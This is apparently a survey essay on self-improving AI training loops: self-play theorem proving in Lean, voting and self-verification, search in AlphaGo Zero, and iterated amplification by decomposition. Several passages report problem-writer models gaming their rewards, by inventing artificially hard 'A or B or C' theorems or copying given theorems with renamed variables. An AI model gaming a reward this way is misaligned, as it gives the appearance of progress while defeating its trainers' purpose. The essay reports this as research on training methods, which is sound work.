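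The gains depend on keeping errors rare. Wrong answers in one round lower accuracy on the next length, which produces more wrong answers, and eventually performance crashes. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. When they inserted errors deliberately, the model tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five.

This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a model training on its own answers must stall after a few rounds. It is also a very favourable case, because a single procedure solves additions of every length and the number of digits measures difficulty exactly. A program generated the problems and controlled how quickly they got harder. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to define difficulty this precisely for mathematics in general or for tasks in ordinary language.

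### A model that writes its own problems

Outside arithmetic, someone or something has to invent the harder problems. In R-Zero and similar loops, a copy of the model writes them and is rewarded according to their difficulty. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that long runs of such loops stall because the problem-writer learns to exploit this reward with problems that are difficult for artificial reasons and teach the solver little.

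They tested this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs exactly. Their targets were 3,323 theorems, translated automatically from school to undergraduate-level mathematics problems. They had removed theorems that earlier provers solved easily and ones that appeared to be false. The solver and the problem-writer both started as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean.

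In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target theorem. For each target the solver has never proved, the problem-writer sees the statement and writes a related theorem that should be easier. The solver also makes eight attempts at this theorem. The problem-writer gets no reward if all eight attempts fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a theorem proved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75.

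Bailey and colleagues address this with a third copy of the model, called the Guide. It rates an invented theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, then adjusts for clarity by adding up to two points for a simple conclusion and one point for having no redundant assumptions. Theorems with highly complex conclusions score zero. The problem-writer's final reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score, so a theorem must be suitably hard and appear useful to earn a high reward.

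Without the Guide, the invented theorems degenerated. More than 80% ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, so it had more training data than with the Guide, but it proved fewer targets.

Bailey and colleagues ran the complete self-play loop for 200 rounds and compared it with the best of three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods, which trained only on the targets. They estimated each method's ceiling by fitting the same kind of curve as Khatri and colleagues. The self-play loop passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its estimated ceiling was 7% higher. The baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in about 4 million generated attempts. The self-play loop proved almost 10% of these, but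 it had about 8 million attempts. Some of its advantage on this subset also comes from how the subset was selected, since it contains only theorems the baseline failed to prove.

After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts per target. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had trained on these theorems and used about 1,900 generations per target, including those spent on invented theorems. Its total also could never fall, because a theorem counted as permanently solved after one successful proof. But the share of targets it could prove within eight attempts also rose steadily, which is stronger evidence of improvement because it shows that the model wasn't just collecting lucky proofs while losing older skills.

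Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete method | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% of targets |
| No Guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Problem-writer frozen at the start | Better than the baseline, worse than having no Guide |
| No Guide, and no target shown to the problem-writer | No better than the baseline |

Freezing the problem-writer is the most direct test of whether a fixed supply of tasks causes stalls. As the solver improved, fewer of the problem-writer's theorems were hard enough to train on, and the loop came to resemble ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. When the problem-writer was trained too, it kept producing theorems that were hard enough.

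Fresh problems were not sufficient, however. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, learns from contrasts within a group, the solver's answers quickly lost their variety. It then solved most problems either every time or never. The problem-writer earned no reward for either kind and stopped learning, and the loop reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without self-play. A loop can therefore run out of useful tasks because of how the solver is trained, even if another model can keep generating new problems.

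### Rewarding problems for what they teach

A model can learn very different things from two equally difficult problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore estimates whether training on an invented problem would help with the tasks that matter. Any solved problem has a gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. The problem-writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the invented problem's gradient and that of a reference problem. The reward is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated.

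A programming experiment used 32 mathematics problems with known solutions as references, which the problem-writer never saw. Averaged over three runs, the new reward beat a difficulty reward by 1.5 points on programming tests and 2.7 points on mathematics tests. The mathematics gain is uncertain because those scores varied by almost 3 points between runs.

The Lean experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets, but here the problem-writer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference was the solver's proof of that theorem. A copy of the theorem has nearly the same gradient as the reference, so the problem-writer learned to earn the reward easily by copying. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of the ones it had been given, and many differed only in variable names.

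*CompassPlay* fixes this by multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 gets 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 gets 0.35. With this change, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on. The loop proved as many targets in 93 rounds as the loop with the difficulty reward did in 150, and it used 40% fewer GPU-hours.

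By round 150 the gap was small, 2,031 targets against 2,010, and each method was run only once. The better reward clearly made the loop faster in this comparison, but there is little evidence that it raised the ceiling.

### Choosing which problems are worth solving

A critic can object that even when the tasks are renewed and the loop no longer needs answers from a stronger teacher, something still has to judge which new problems are worth solving. That judgment may require the same ability the loop is supposed to produce.

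The experiments support part of this objection, because every successful loop had outside help choosing its tasks. Lee and colleagues used a program that counted digits. Bailey and colleagues supplied a list of targets and wrote the Guide's scoring rules by hand, after reading the problems from a long trial run and identifying their flaws. They also used GPT-4.1 mini to write 2,048 examples that taught the Guide to format its ratings. Without access to the targets or a Guide, the problem-writer produced many difficult theorems that didn't help the solver prove more of the targets.

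Difficulty alone doesn't ensure breadth either. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, notes that self-written problems can narrow to a few familiar types within a few rounds, even when their wording varies. His method sorts new problems into 128 regions and gives a bonus for those in neglected regions. It scored about 4 points higher than R-Zero on AMC, a set of mathematics competition problems. But the regions come from about 12,500 existing problems in MATH, so here too people had already decided what was worth covering.

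Theory has a similar gap. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, represent theorems as points in an infinite network, where two theorems are linked if they are about equally hard for every prover. If the network is well enough connected, a problem-writer that moves at random from known theorems to their neighbours lets the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. However, the proof assumes that the problem-writer can find those neighbours efficiently. They also point out that the growing collection could be mostly ever more complicated arithmetic.

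The objection is weaker if it means that choosing tasks is as hard as solving them. The Lean targets were statements without proofs, and people can state many problems they can't solve. Showing these statements to the problem-writer accounted for most of the improvement over the baseline. The Guide added 1.6 points to the estimated ceiling, not much more than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fit, though the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. The Guide was a copy of the small starting model and never improved, but its judgements still kept the invented theorems from degenerating for 200 rounds. Iterated amplification can also use this kind of help, because the human in Christiano's scheme chooses the subquestions.

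This reply works best where a program can check the answers. Without a checker, a loop can't measure the solver's success rate, so it can't select problems at the right level. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that tasks in such areas may swing between trivial and too hard to give a clear signal. Even in Lean, the complete method's estimated ceiling left a third of the targets unproved, though some of those may be false statements that the screening missed.

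Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of problem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on the loop's own history, giving high scores to invented theorems that the solver learned from shortly before it proved the target. This would give the loop its own evidence about which problems are useful, but they have not yet tested it.

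## Weak amplification by sampling, voting and search

A loop with a good supply of problems can still stall if its amplification step adds too little. Distillation can improve the model only where the amplified system outperforms it. If sampling and checking raise accuracy from 70% to 71%, a perfect copy of the amplified system gains one point, and an imperfect copy may gain nothing. If this explains a plateau, a stronger amplification step should restart progress with the same model and problems.

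### Training on unselected answers

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran loops with almost no amplification step. They first trained language models to show a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism. Each later model then learned to imitate its predecessor's answers, and nobody picked out the better ones. Another language model scored the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as strengthened if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points above its level in the first trained model. (They call this "amplification", a different sense of the word.)

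The traits mostly persisted or faded. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs strengthened a trait. Successes in the chat version were rare and fragile. When the researchers repeated one ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, none of the repeats reproduced it.

Preference training was the exception. In each round, the researchers trained the newest model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. Traits grew steadily stronger, in some runs to an extreme. Restarting from the original model in every round mostly prevented this. The comparison partly acts as an amplification step, because it pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved. But it doesn't measure whether that direction is an improvement, and the answers often drifted into short, repetitive sentences.

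These experiments measured traits, so they can't show where ability would level off. But they provide a baseline, which is that repeated imitation without selection mostly preserves what is already there.

### Eight attempts and a perfect checker

The simplest real amplification step is to sample several answers and keep a correct one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, eight independent attempts with a perfect checker succeed with probability

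1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| One attempt | Eight attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The gain is largest when p is about 0.26 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.8 the gain can be at most 0.2, and at p = 0.01 eight attempts usually all fail. A model with a mediocre average can therefore gain almost nothing from this step. If it solves half of its problems 99% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, eight attempts raise its average from 49.6% to 50.4%.

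If distillation lost nothing, repeated rounds could solve the hard problems. A problem at p = 0.01 would go to 0.08, then 0.47, then 0.99, because three rounds would be equivalent to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 attempts by the original model. But the first round finds a solution to only about 8% of such problems, and progress on the others depends on whether training on those solutions helps the model solve them.

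### When the commonest answer is wrong

Without a checker, a loop can take a vote among its samples. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if it appears less than half the time. If 30% of the samples give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote over many samples will almost always be right.

Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model chooses the right one 40% of the time. The majority of nine samples is right only 27% of the time. If the next model learns to match that vote exactly, the majority of nine of its samples is right only 6% of the time. With a perfect checker, eight attempts would have raised accuracy on the same question from 40% to 98%.

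On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, the same two votes raise accuracy to 73% and then 94%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would stay at 50%, even though the model's answers to every question were becoming much more consistent.

### Measuring what self-judgement adds

A model can also mark its own answers one by one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced the generation–verification gap to measure how much this helps. If f is the model that answers and g is the model that judges, the gap is

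gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

J(f) is the average score of model f's answers. The reweighted model f_g gives each answer y to a question x a probability proportional to f(y | x) · w, where the weight w depends on how model g judges y. For plain filtering, w is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In a closed loop, f and g are the same model. The next model's average score improves on f's by at least the gap, J(f_g) − J(f), minus the score lost in distillation.

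The size of the gap in one round doesn't determine how long the loop will keep improving. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and a judge accepts all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, filtering keeps 40 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 57%. If the judge rejects a new random half of the wrong answers each time, the next two rounds reach 73% and 84%. But if it always accepts the same kinds of mistake, the first round removes every error it can detect and accuracy stays at 57%, even though the first gap was 17 points in both cases.

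Song and colleagues measured gaps in several families of models, before any post-training, with up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each answer once. They compared three ways of judging:

- In multiple-choice verification, the score is the probability that the model gives to the label "Correct".
- In chain-of-thought verification, the model explains its reasoning before it gives a verdict or a mark out of ten.
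- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

The gaps varied widely by task, as these results for two Qwen-2 models show. The trivia figures come from multiple-choice verification and the others from chain-of-thought verification.

| Task | 7B accuracy | 7B gap | 72B accuracy | 72B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.4% | 2.4 | 81.7% | 2.5 |
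| Natural Questions (trivia) | 29.1% | 0.8 | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 2.1% | −0.1 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model gains almost nothing by judging its own answers. A sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, but only the largest models could check one reliably enough to benefit. For them, self-judgement was a strong amplification step, and it roughly tripled the 72B model's accuracy.

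Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves this way. Their GSM8K results are less clear-cut, since two of the three small models they name have small positive gaps under nearly every method.

They then repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. With chain-of-thought verification, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. With multiple-choice verification, tested on the 7B model, it fell almost to zero after one round, even though it had started larger (7.2 points, compared with 4.1 for chain-of-thought). Multiple-choice verification tended to push accuracy on each question to one extreme immediately, whereas chain-of-thought verification improved most questions slightly. A method that stalls sooner may therefore just have made its gains faster.

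These closing gaps look more like what the judge with fixed blind spots would produce. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, which suggests that the models were giving less varied answers and settling on wrong ones for some questions. This loss of variety disappeared when true answers replaced the model's judgements. The Vanilla loop of Wang and colleagues also used true answers but still lost variety after its fourth round, so accurate checking may only delay the problem.

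Song and colleagues also found ways to strengthen the amplification step. Keeping only the answers that passed all three of their multiple-choice and chain-of-thought tests raised the 72B Qwen-2 model's gap on GSM8K from about 2.5 points to 3.7. Using a larger model as the judge also increased the gap, but the loop is no longer closed because the judgments come from another model.

### Why the gap closes in theory

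Sun and colleagues express their model of the closing gap as a pair of equations. They measure quality by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to an answer, so lower is better. Let U_s be the uncertainty of direct answers, U_v that of the answers the model selects, and G = U_s − U_v the gap between them. The equations are

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b).

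Time t counts passes through the training questions, and α, β, k and b are constants fitted to each run. Subtracting the second equation from the first and solving gives

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α − β)t),

where G₀ is the starting gap. U_s and U_v level off at the same rate.

For example, suppose the gap starts at 0.5, b/k is 0.1, and direct answers improve twice as fast as selected ones. The uncertainty of direct answers falls by 0.8 in total, and that of selected answers by 0.4. The loop stops when the gap reaches 0.1. Selected answers are still slightly better at that point, but the model no longer learns from the difference.

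The plateau follows from the assumption that direct answers improve faster than selected ones (α > β). If both improved at the same rate, the gap would stay constant and the equations would predict steady, unlimited improvement. Christiano's proposal needs selected answers to keep pace with direct ones. Sun and colleagues' equations describe what happens when the advantage of selected answers shrinks, but they don't explain why it must shrink.

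Over ten passes, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty on MATH and GSM8K, with two ways of judging answers. However, the loop trained directly on the selected answers to lower their uncertainty, so some decline in uncertainty was almost guaranteed.

Accuracy usually rose as uncertainty fell. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on its MATH training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. But on the same dataset, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini became less accurate after several passes while their uncertainty kept falling, which would count as progress under the equations. Sun and colleagues suspect that these models were learning wrong answers they were confident in.

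Replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, raised final accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 0.8 points. Answers from a stronger model add little when the smaller model is already nearly as accurate. DeepSeek-V3 scored 60% on MATH, well above what either smaller model had reached by itself, but its 91% on GSM8K was only about 3 points better than theirs.

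### Taking more samples

If weak amplification causes the stall, the obvious remedy seems to be taking more samples. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems with images in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*. They had Qwen2-VL-7B attempt each problem several times and kept the attempts that reached the correct answer. In each round, they retrained the original model on the new collection.

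After one round, the loop with 16 attempts per problem scored 3.89 points higher than the loop with four, but after five rounds it scored 0.39 points lower. Both loops improved quickly at first and then levelled off, so the extra samples mainly produced some of the gains earlier.

Drawing more samples per problem doesn't change the balance of easy and hard problems in the training data. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, k attempts give k·p correct solutions on average. So a problem with p = 0.8 supplies 80 times as many correct solutions as a problem with p = 0.01, whether k is 4 or 16. In Guo and colleagues' data, the easiest of five difficulty levels supplied 51.1% of the correct solutions and the hardest supplied 1.5%.

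Changing the mix of solutions worked better. One method repeated existing solutions until every problem with at least one success appeared equally often. With 16 attempts per problem, this raised the final score from 43.0% to 47.1% without generating any new solutions, though the average gain over three tests was only about 1 point. Another method restarted the model from partway through successful solutions to problems it seldom solved, and reached 47.7%. A plateau that looks like weak amplification can therefore come partly from how the loop uses its samples.

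Guo and colleagues also used InternVL2.5-4B to compare training on 40 attempts from one fixed model with training on eight attempts from each of five rounds, where the model changed between rounds. The five rounds gave a higher average score, 49.7% against 48.1%. Both sets had the same number of attempts, so the gain came from using successive models.

### Search that improves with training

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a loop built around a much stronger amplification step. SOAR solves ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the task is to work out, from a few pairs of coloured grids, the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The language model writes 3,000 Python programs for a puzzle, then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones, using feedback on where their output was wrong. SOAR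 chooses the final answers by a vote, weighted by how well each program fits the given examples.

The distillation step trains the model on failed programs as well as successful ones. A program that outputs the wrong grids is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, one whose answers are those grids. Relabelling failures this way lets the model learn from puzzles it can't yet solve, where ordinary filtering would keep nothing. The model also trains on repairs that worked.

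The table gives the share of 400 test puzzles that each of five models solved at successive stages. The last column shows the share after two more rounds, in which the models trained on the test puzzles without seeing the answers.

| Model | One attempt | 6,000 samples | Samples and repairs | Training on own data | Training on pooled data | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
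| Qwen 14B | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 1.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

With the original 7B model, search alone levelled off after about 5,200 attempts. One round of training improved results at every number of attempts, and later rounds improved them again, though each new model's results also levelled off with more attempts. The loop could therefore keep improving after search with one model had levelled off, because training changed the model doing the search.

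The two training columns give reason for some caution about bootstrapping. Models trained only on data from their own searches gained between 2 and 9 points. Gains were larger with data pooled from all five models over every round. For the 7B model, this pool included programs written by models up to 17 times its size. The pool also covered more rounds, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of other models' data from the benefit of running the loop longer.

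Voting missed some of the correct answers that the search found. A perfect judge, picking a correct answer whenever one existed, would have raised the models' scores by 9.5 points on average. Gains also shrank over the rounds. Pourcel and colleagues leave open whether the limits are "intrinsic or methodological", but they suspect a lack of variety among the programs. Variety kept falling on puzzles the model had solved, while on unsolved puzzles it fell after the first round and then held steady.

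### Why search kept working in Go

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case of an amplification step that stayed useful for a long time. Its neural network estimates which moves in a Go position are good and who will win. A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds much better moves than the network does alone. The network then trains to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The next search starts from better estimates, so the amplified system improves along with the network.

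AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. The magazine gives 1,600 simulations per game, but this was probably the number per move, because the program ran a new search in every position. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

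After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that earlier version. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a difference of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. The difference here is 1,446 points, which implies that AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 4,000.

Go has a ceiling too, since nobody can beat perfect play, but that ceiling was far above the program's starting level. The search also had several advantages that most language tasks don't offer.

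| Condition in Go | Most language tasks |
|---|---|
| The rules determine exactly what position follows each move | No program can work out exactly what follows from a plan or an argument |
| Every game ends with a definite result | Only some tasks, such as proofs and programs with tests, have an exact check |
| A position has at most a few hundred legal moves | The number of possible next sentences is practically unlimited |
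| The opponent improves along with the player | The problems stay the same unless someone or something writes harder ones |
| Search supplies a better target for every move | A check on the final answer gives one mark to the whole solution |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar method to chess and shogi, so its success did not depend on anything specific to Go. But both games meet all five conditions, so the result does not show how many of them a loop needs.

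The theorem-proving software Lean checks finished proofs and also computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step. But the solver in Bailey and colleagues' loop attempted only whole proofs, so it got no credit for a promising start to a failed proof. A tree search can use such partial progress, and so can a system that splits a problem into parts and solves each one.

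## Amplification by breaking problems into parts

Voting and filtering choose among complete answers, so they can only return an answer the model has already produced. Christiano's amplification step builds an answer from subanswers, so it may return one that no single copy of the model would ever have given.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in a million tries, too rarely for sampling to find a solution in practice. A system that checks each step before moving on needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 in total. A pass@k test on the whole problem would count it as unsolvable for the model, even though each step is easy.

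The saving in this example comes from checking the parts. If 20 copies are each right half the time, all 20 are right only about once in a million tries, so splitting alone would not provide the saving. Without a checker, decomposition helps only if a copy answers a part more reliably when given only that part than when working through the whole problem. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, a write-up from an open-source AI research group, tested this with GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions.

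| Levels of nesting | Whole expression at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Working step by step multiplied accuracy by about four at one level of nesting and by almost eleven at three levels. But accuracy fell steeply with depth, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A model trained directly on answers to three-level problems would learn mostly from wrong ones. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid this by training the model until it solves one level reliably, then using it to produce training answers for the next.

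### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested that idea on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in the human's place.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation many times | Do half of the applications, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Find a variable's value | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
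| Find the label of a connected group of points | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step of the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Set the first unknown digit to 0 and then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

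A permutation of 64 items is a rule that sends each item to a place in the list, with no two items sharing a place. To find where an item ends up after 13 applications, the program queries the model X for the item's position after six. It then queries X for where the item in that position goes after another six. The program itself looks up the last application. Either of X's answers may be wrong, but the lookup is always correct.

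The steps of the loop ran at the same time instead of in separate rounds. The program answered questions with X's help, the second model that imitated the program worked with X to answer many more, and X trained on those answers. X first learned to apply a permutation two or three times, which the program could do with lookups alone. It then learned to apply one four to seven times, and eventually as many as 63. The problems also grew from 8 items to 64, getting larger each time X matched at least 85% of its training answers.

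At each new depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. X still learned all five tasks, with modestly more training steps than a model trained on the true answers and about twice the computation per question. The amplification loop needed only the thousands of queries in the table, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

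The route-finding task uses a less obvious kind of decomposition. To choose the first step of a route, the program queries X with that same question. It then compares X's answer with an alternative, sometimes a random neighbouring point, and uses X's distance estimates to pick the better one. The amplified system can therefore improve on X's answer even when the question does not break into smaller ones.

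Like Lee and colleagues' addition loop, these results are a counterexample to the claim that a model must stall if nobody checks its answers. But they show little about where loops on open-ended tasks would level off, because the programmers already knew a correct way to split every question. For repeated permutations, a computer could get the right answer slowly by following the decomposition all the way down, and X learned to get it quickly. A perfect score was possible on every task, so the experiments could not show what happens when the splitting is only roughly right. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

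### Summarising books piece by piece

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, turned to summarising books, a task with no exact answer. The team worked at OpenAI, with Christiano among its managers, and used versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel, so they used a fixed rule to cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained.

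People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to train it further by reinforcement learning. They could judge a summary of summaries without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data on whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The main test used 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries out of seven. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a six and more than 15% received a five, scores that human summaries sometimes received. But the model's average score was well below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

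Training on the upper levels of the tree brought little benefit. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as a model trained at every level. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. This resembles the stalls in other loops, but Wu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

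"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" suggests that errors accumulate as summaries are themselves summarized, since whole-book summaries received lower ratings than summaries at any single level. Grading could not correct this because people compared each summary only with the text it summarized, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary would score well. Each round of training also changed the lower summaries, so the upper levels kept receiving text unlike what they had trained on. However, more training on the lowest level generally improved the level above, which is the kind of gain that iterated amplification depends on.

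Splitting the text caused some of the errors. The model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for a character's hand, and it reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance. Wu and colleagues also point to mystery novels, where a detail may matter only in light of a later chapter, and to feelings that build up through hints too small for any chapter summary to include.

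The project tested whether decomposition could supply a training signal for each part of a large task. The signal was useful at the bottom of the tree but weak at the top. The project never trained a model to summarise a whole book in one pass, so it did not complete a full round in Christiano's sense.

### People who see only part of a problem

Ought, a research organisation, studied decomposition with people in place of models. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment Ought ran from September to November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Players solved some problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

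One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The player made the most progress when someone had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser later said that the experiment was mostly inconclusive, because the difficulty could have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

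Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the claim counted as false.

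Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true claims from false ones. With the full arguments and the most favourable settings, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. With more ordinary settings (a low-to-middling estimate for each step and a threshold of 50%), it classified only 59% of the claims correctly. Ought also could not tell from its data whether arguments with subclaims did better than quotations alone.

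Missing context again caused many of the errors. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The review makes clear elsewhere that they are adults, but the evidence is too scattered to fit in a short quotation. Ought examined nine false claims that the method had accepted, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked the absence of a key piece of evidence. Someone who wanted to mislead the judges could exploit this by spreading a flaw across many steps so that no single step looked wrong.

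### How small errors add up

If an answer depends on 100 subanswers all being right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each subanswer is right 99.9% of the time, this rises to about 90%.

The same arithmetic applies across rounds. Suppose each question splits into ten parts and a model fails on 1% of the parts. The amplified system then fails about 10% of the time. If distillation preserves that failure rate, the next amplified system fails 63% of the time, the same rate as if each question were split into 100 parts at once.

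Voting can reverse the trend. If three copies answer each part independently and the system takes the majority answer, the failure rate per part drops from 1% to about 0.03%, and all 100 parts are correct 97% of the time. With ten parts per round, the amplified system's failure rate is 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. Under the same assumptions, this works only if the model's initial failure rate is below about 3.5%. If it starts at 5%, the failure rate rises to 7%, 13% and 39% over three rounds, much like Lee and colleagues' error avalanche.

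These figures assume that the copies make mistakes independently. Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so when one gets a question wrong, the others often do too, and a vote then picks the wrong answer. The next table shows the chance that all 100 parts are right when each copy is 99% reliable but some of its errors are on questions that every copy gets wrong.

| Errors that all copies share | One try | Vote of three | Vote of very many |
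|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Half | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% | 37% |

When half of the errors are shared, three votes give nearly all the benefit of voting. Further progress needs a different source of information, such as an outside check, a different model, or another way to split the problem.

However, requiring every part to be right is the worst case. In a comparison of two transit plans, one poor cost estimate among many may not change the conclusion. A system can also notice some errors, as the 2018 program did when it returned a question mark for subanswers that were inconsistent or inconclusive.

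Open-ended answers are harder to combine. Two good chapter summaries rarely use the same words, so counting matching answers can't pick a winner. In reliability amplification, a proposed solution, three copies discuss the problem, each proposes an answer, and all three vote on which proposals are acceptable. The method was originally meant to contain rare but harmful behaviour, but it also applies to ordinary mistakes. It requires that sound copies can recognise a good proposal better than chance, and that a faulty copy isn't much more capable than the others. Discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent solving the problem, so each round gives up some capability for reliability. The loop makes progress only if the other gains outweigh that loss.

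### Problems that do not split cleanly

Even perfectly reliable copies would be of little use if hard problems did not split into parts that can be solved separately. Critics of this approach, which they call problem factorization, argue that most difficult intellectual work does not split this way, and they draw much of their evidence from workplaces. Ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them, but they explain things to each other constantly and end up with overlapping knowledge of the project. The best fix for a faulty laser may be a change to an algorithm, which nobody would find if the laser and the algorithm were separate subproblems. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would ruin the project. Recursion makes the requirement stricter, since one subproblem that won't split can block every problem that depends on it.

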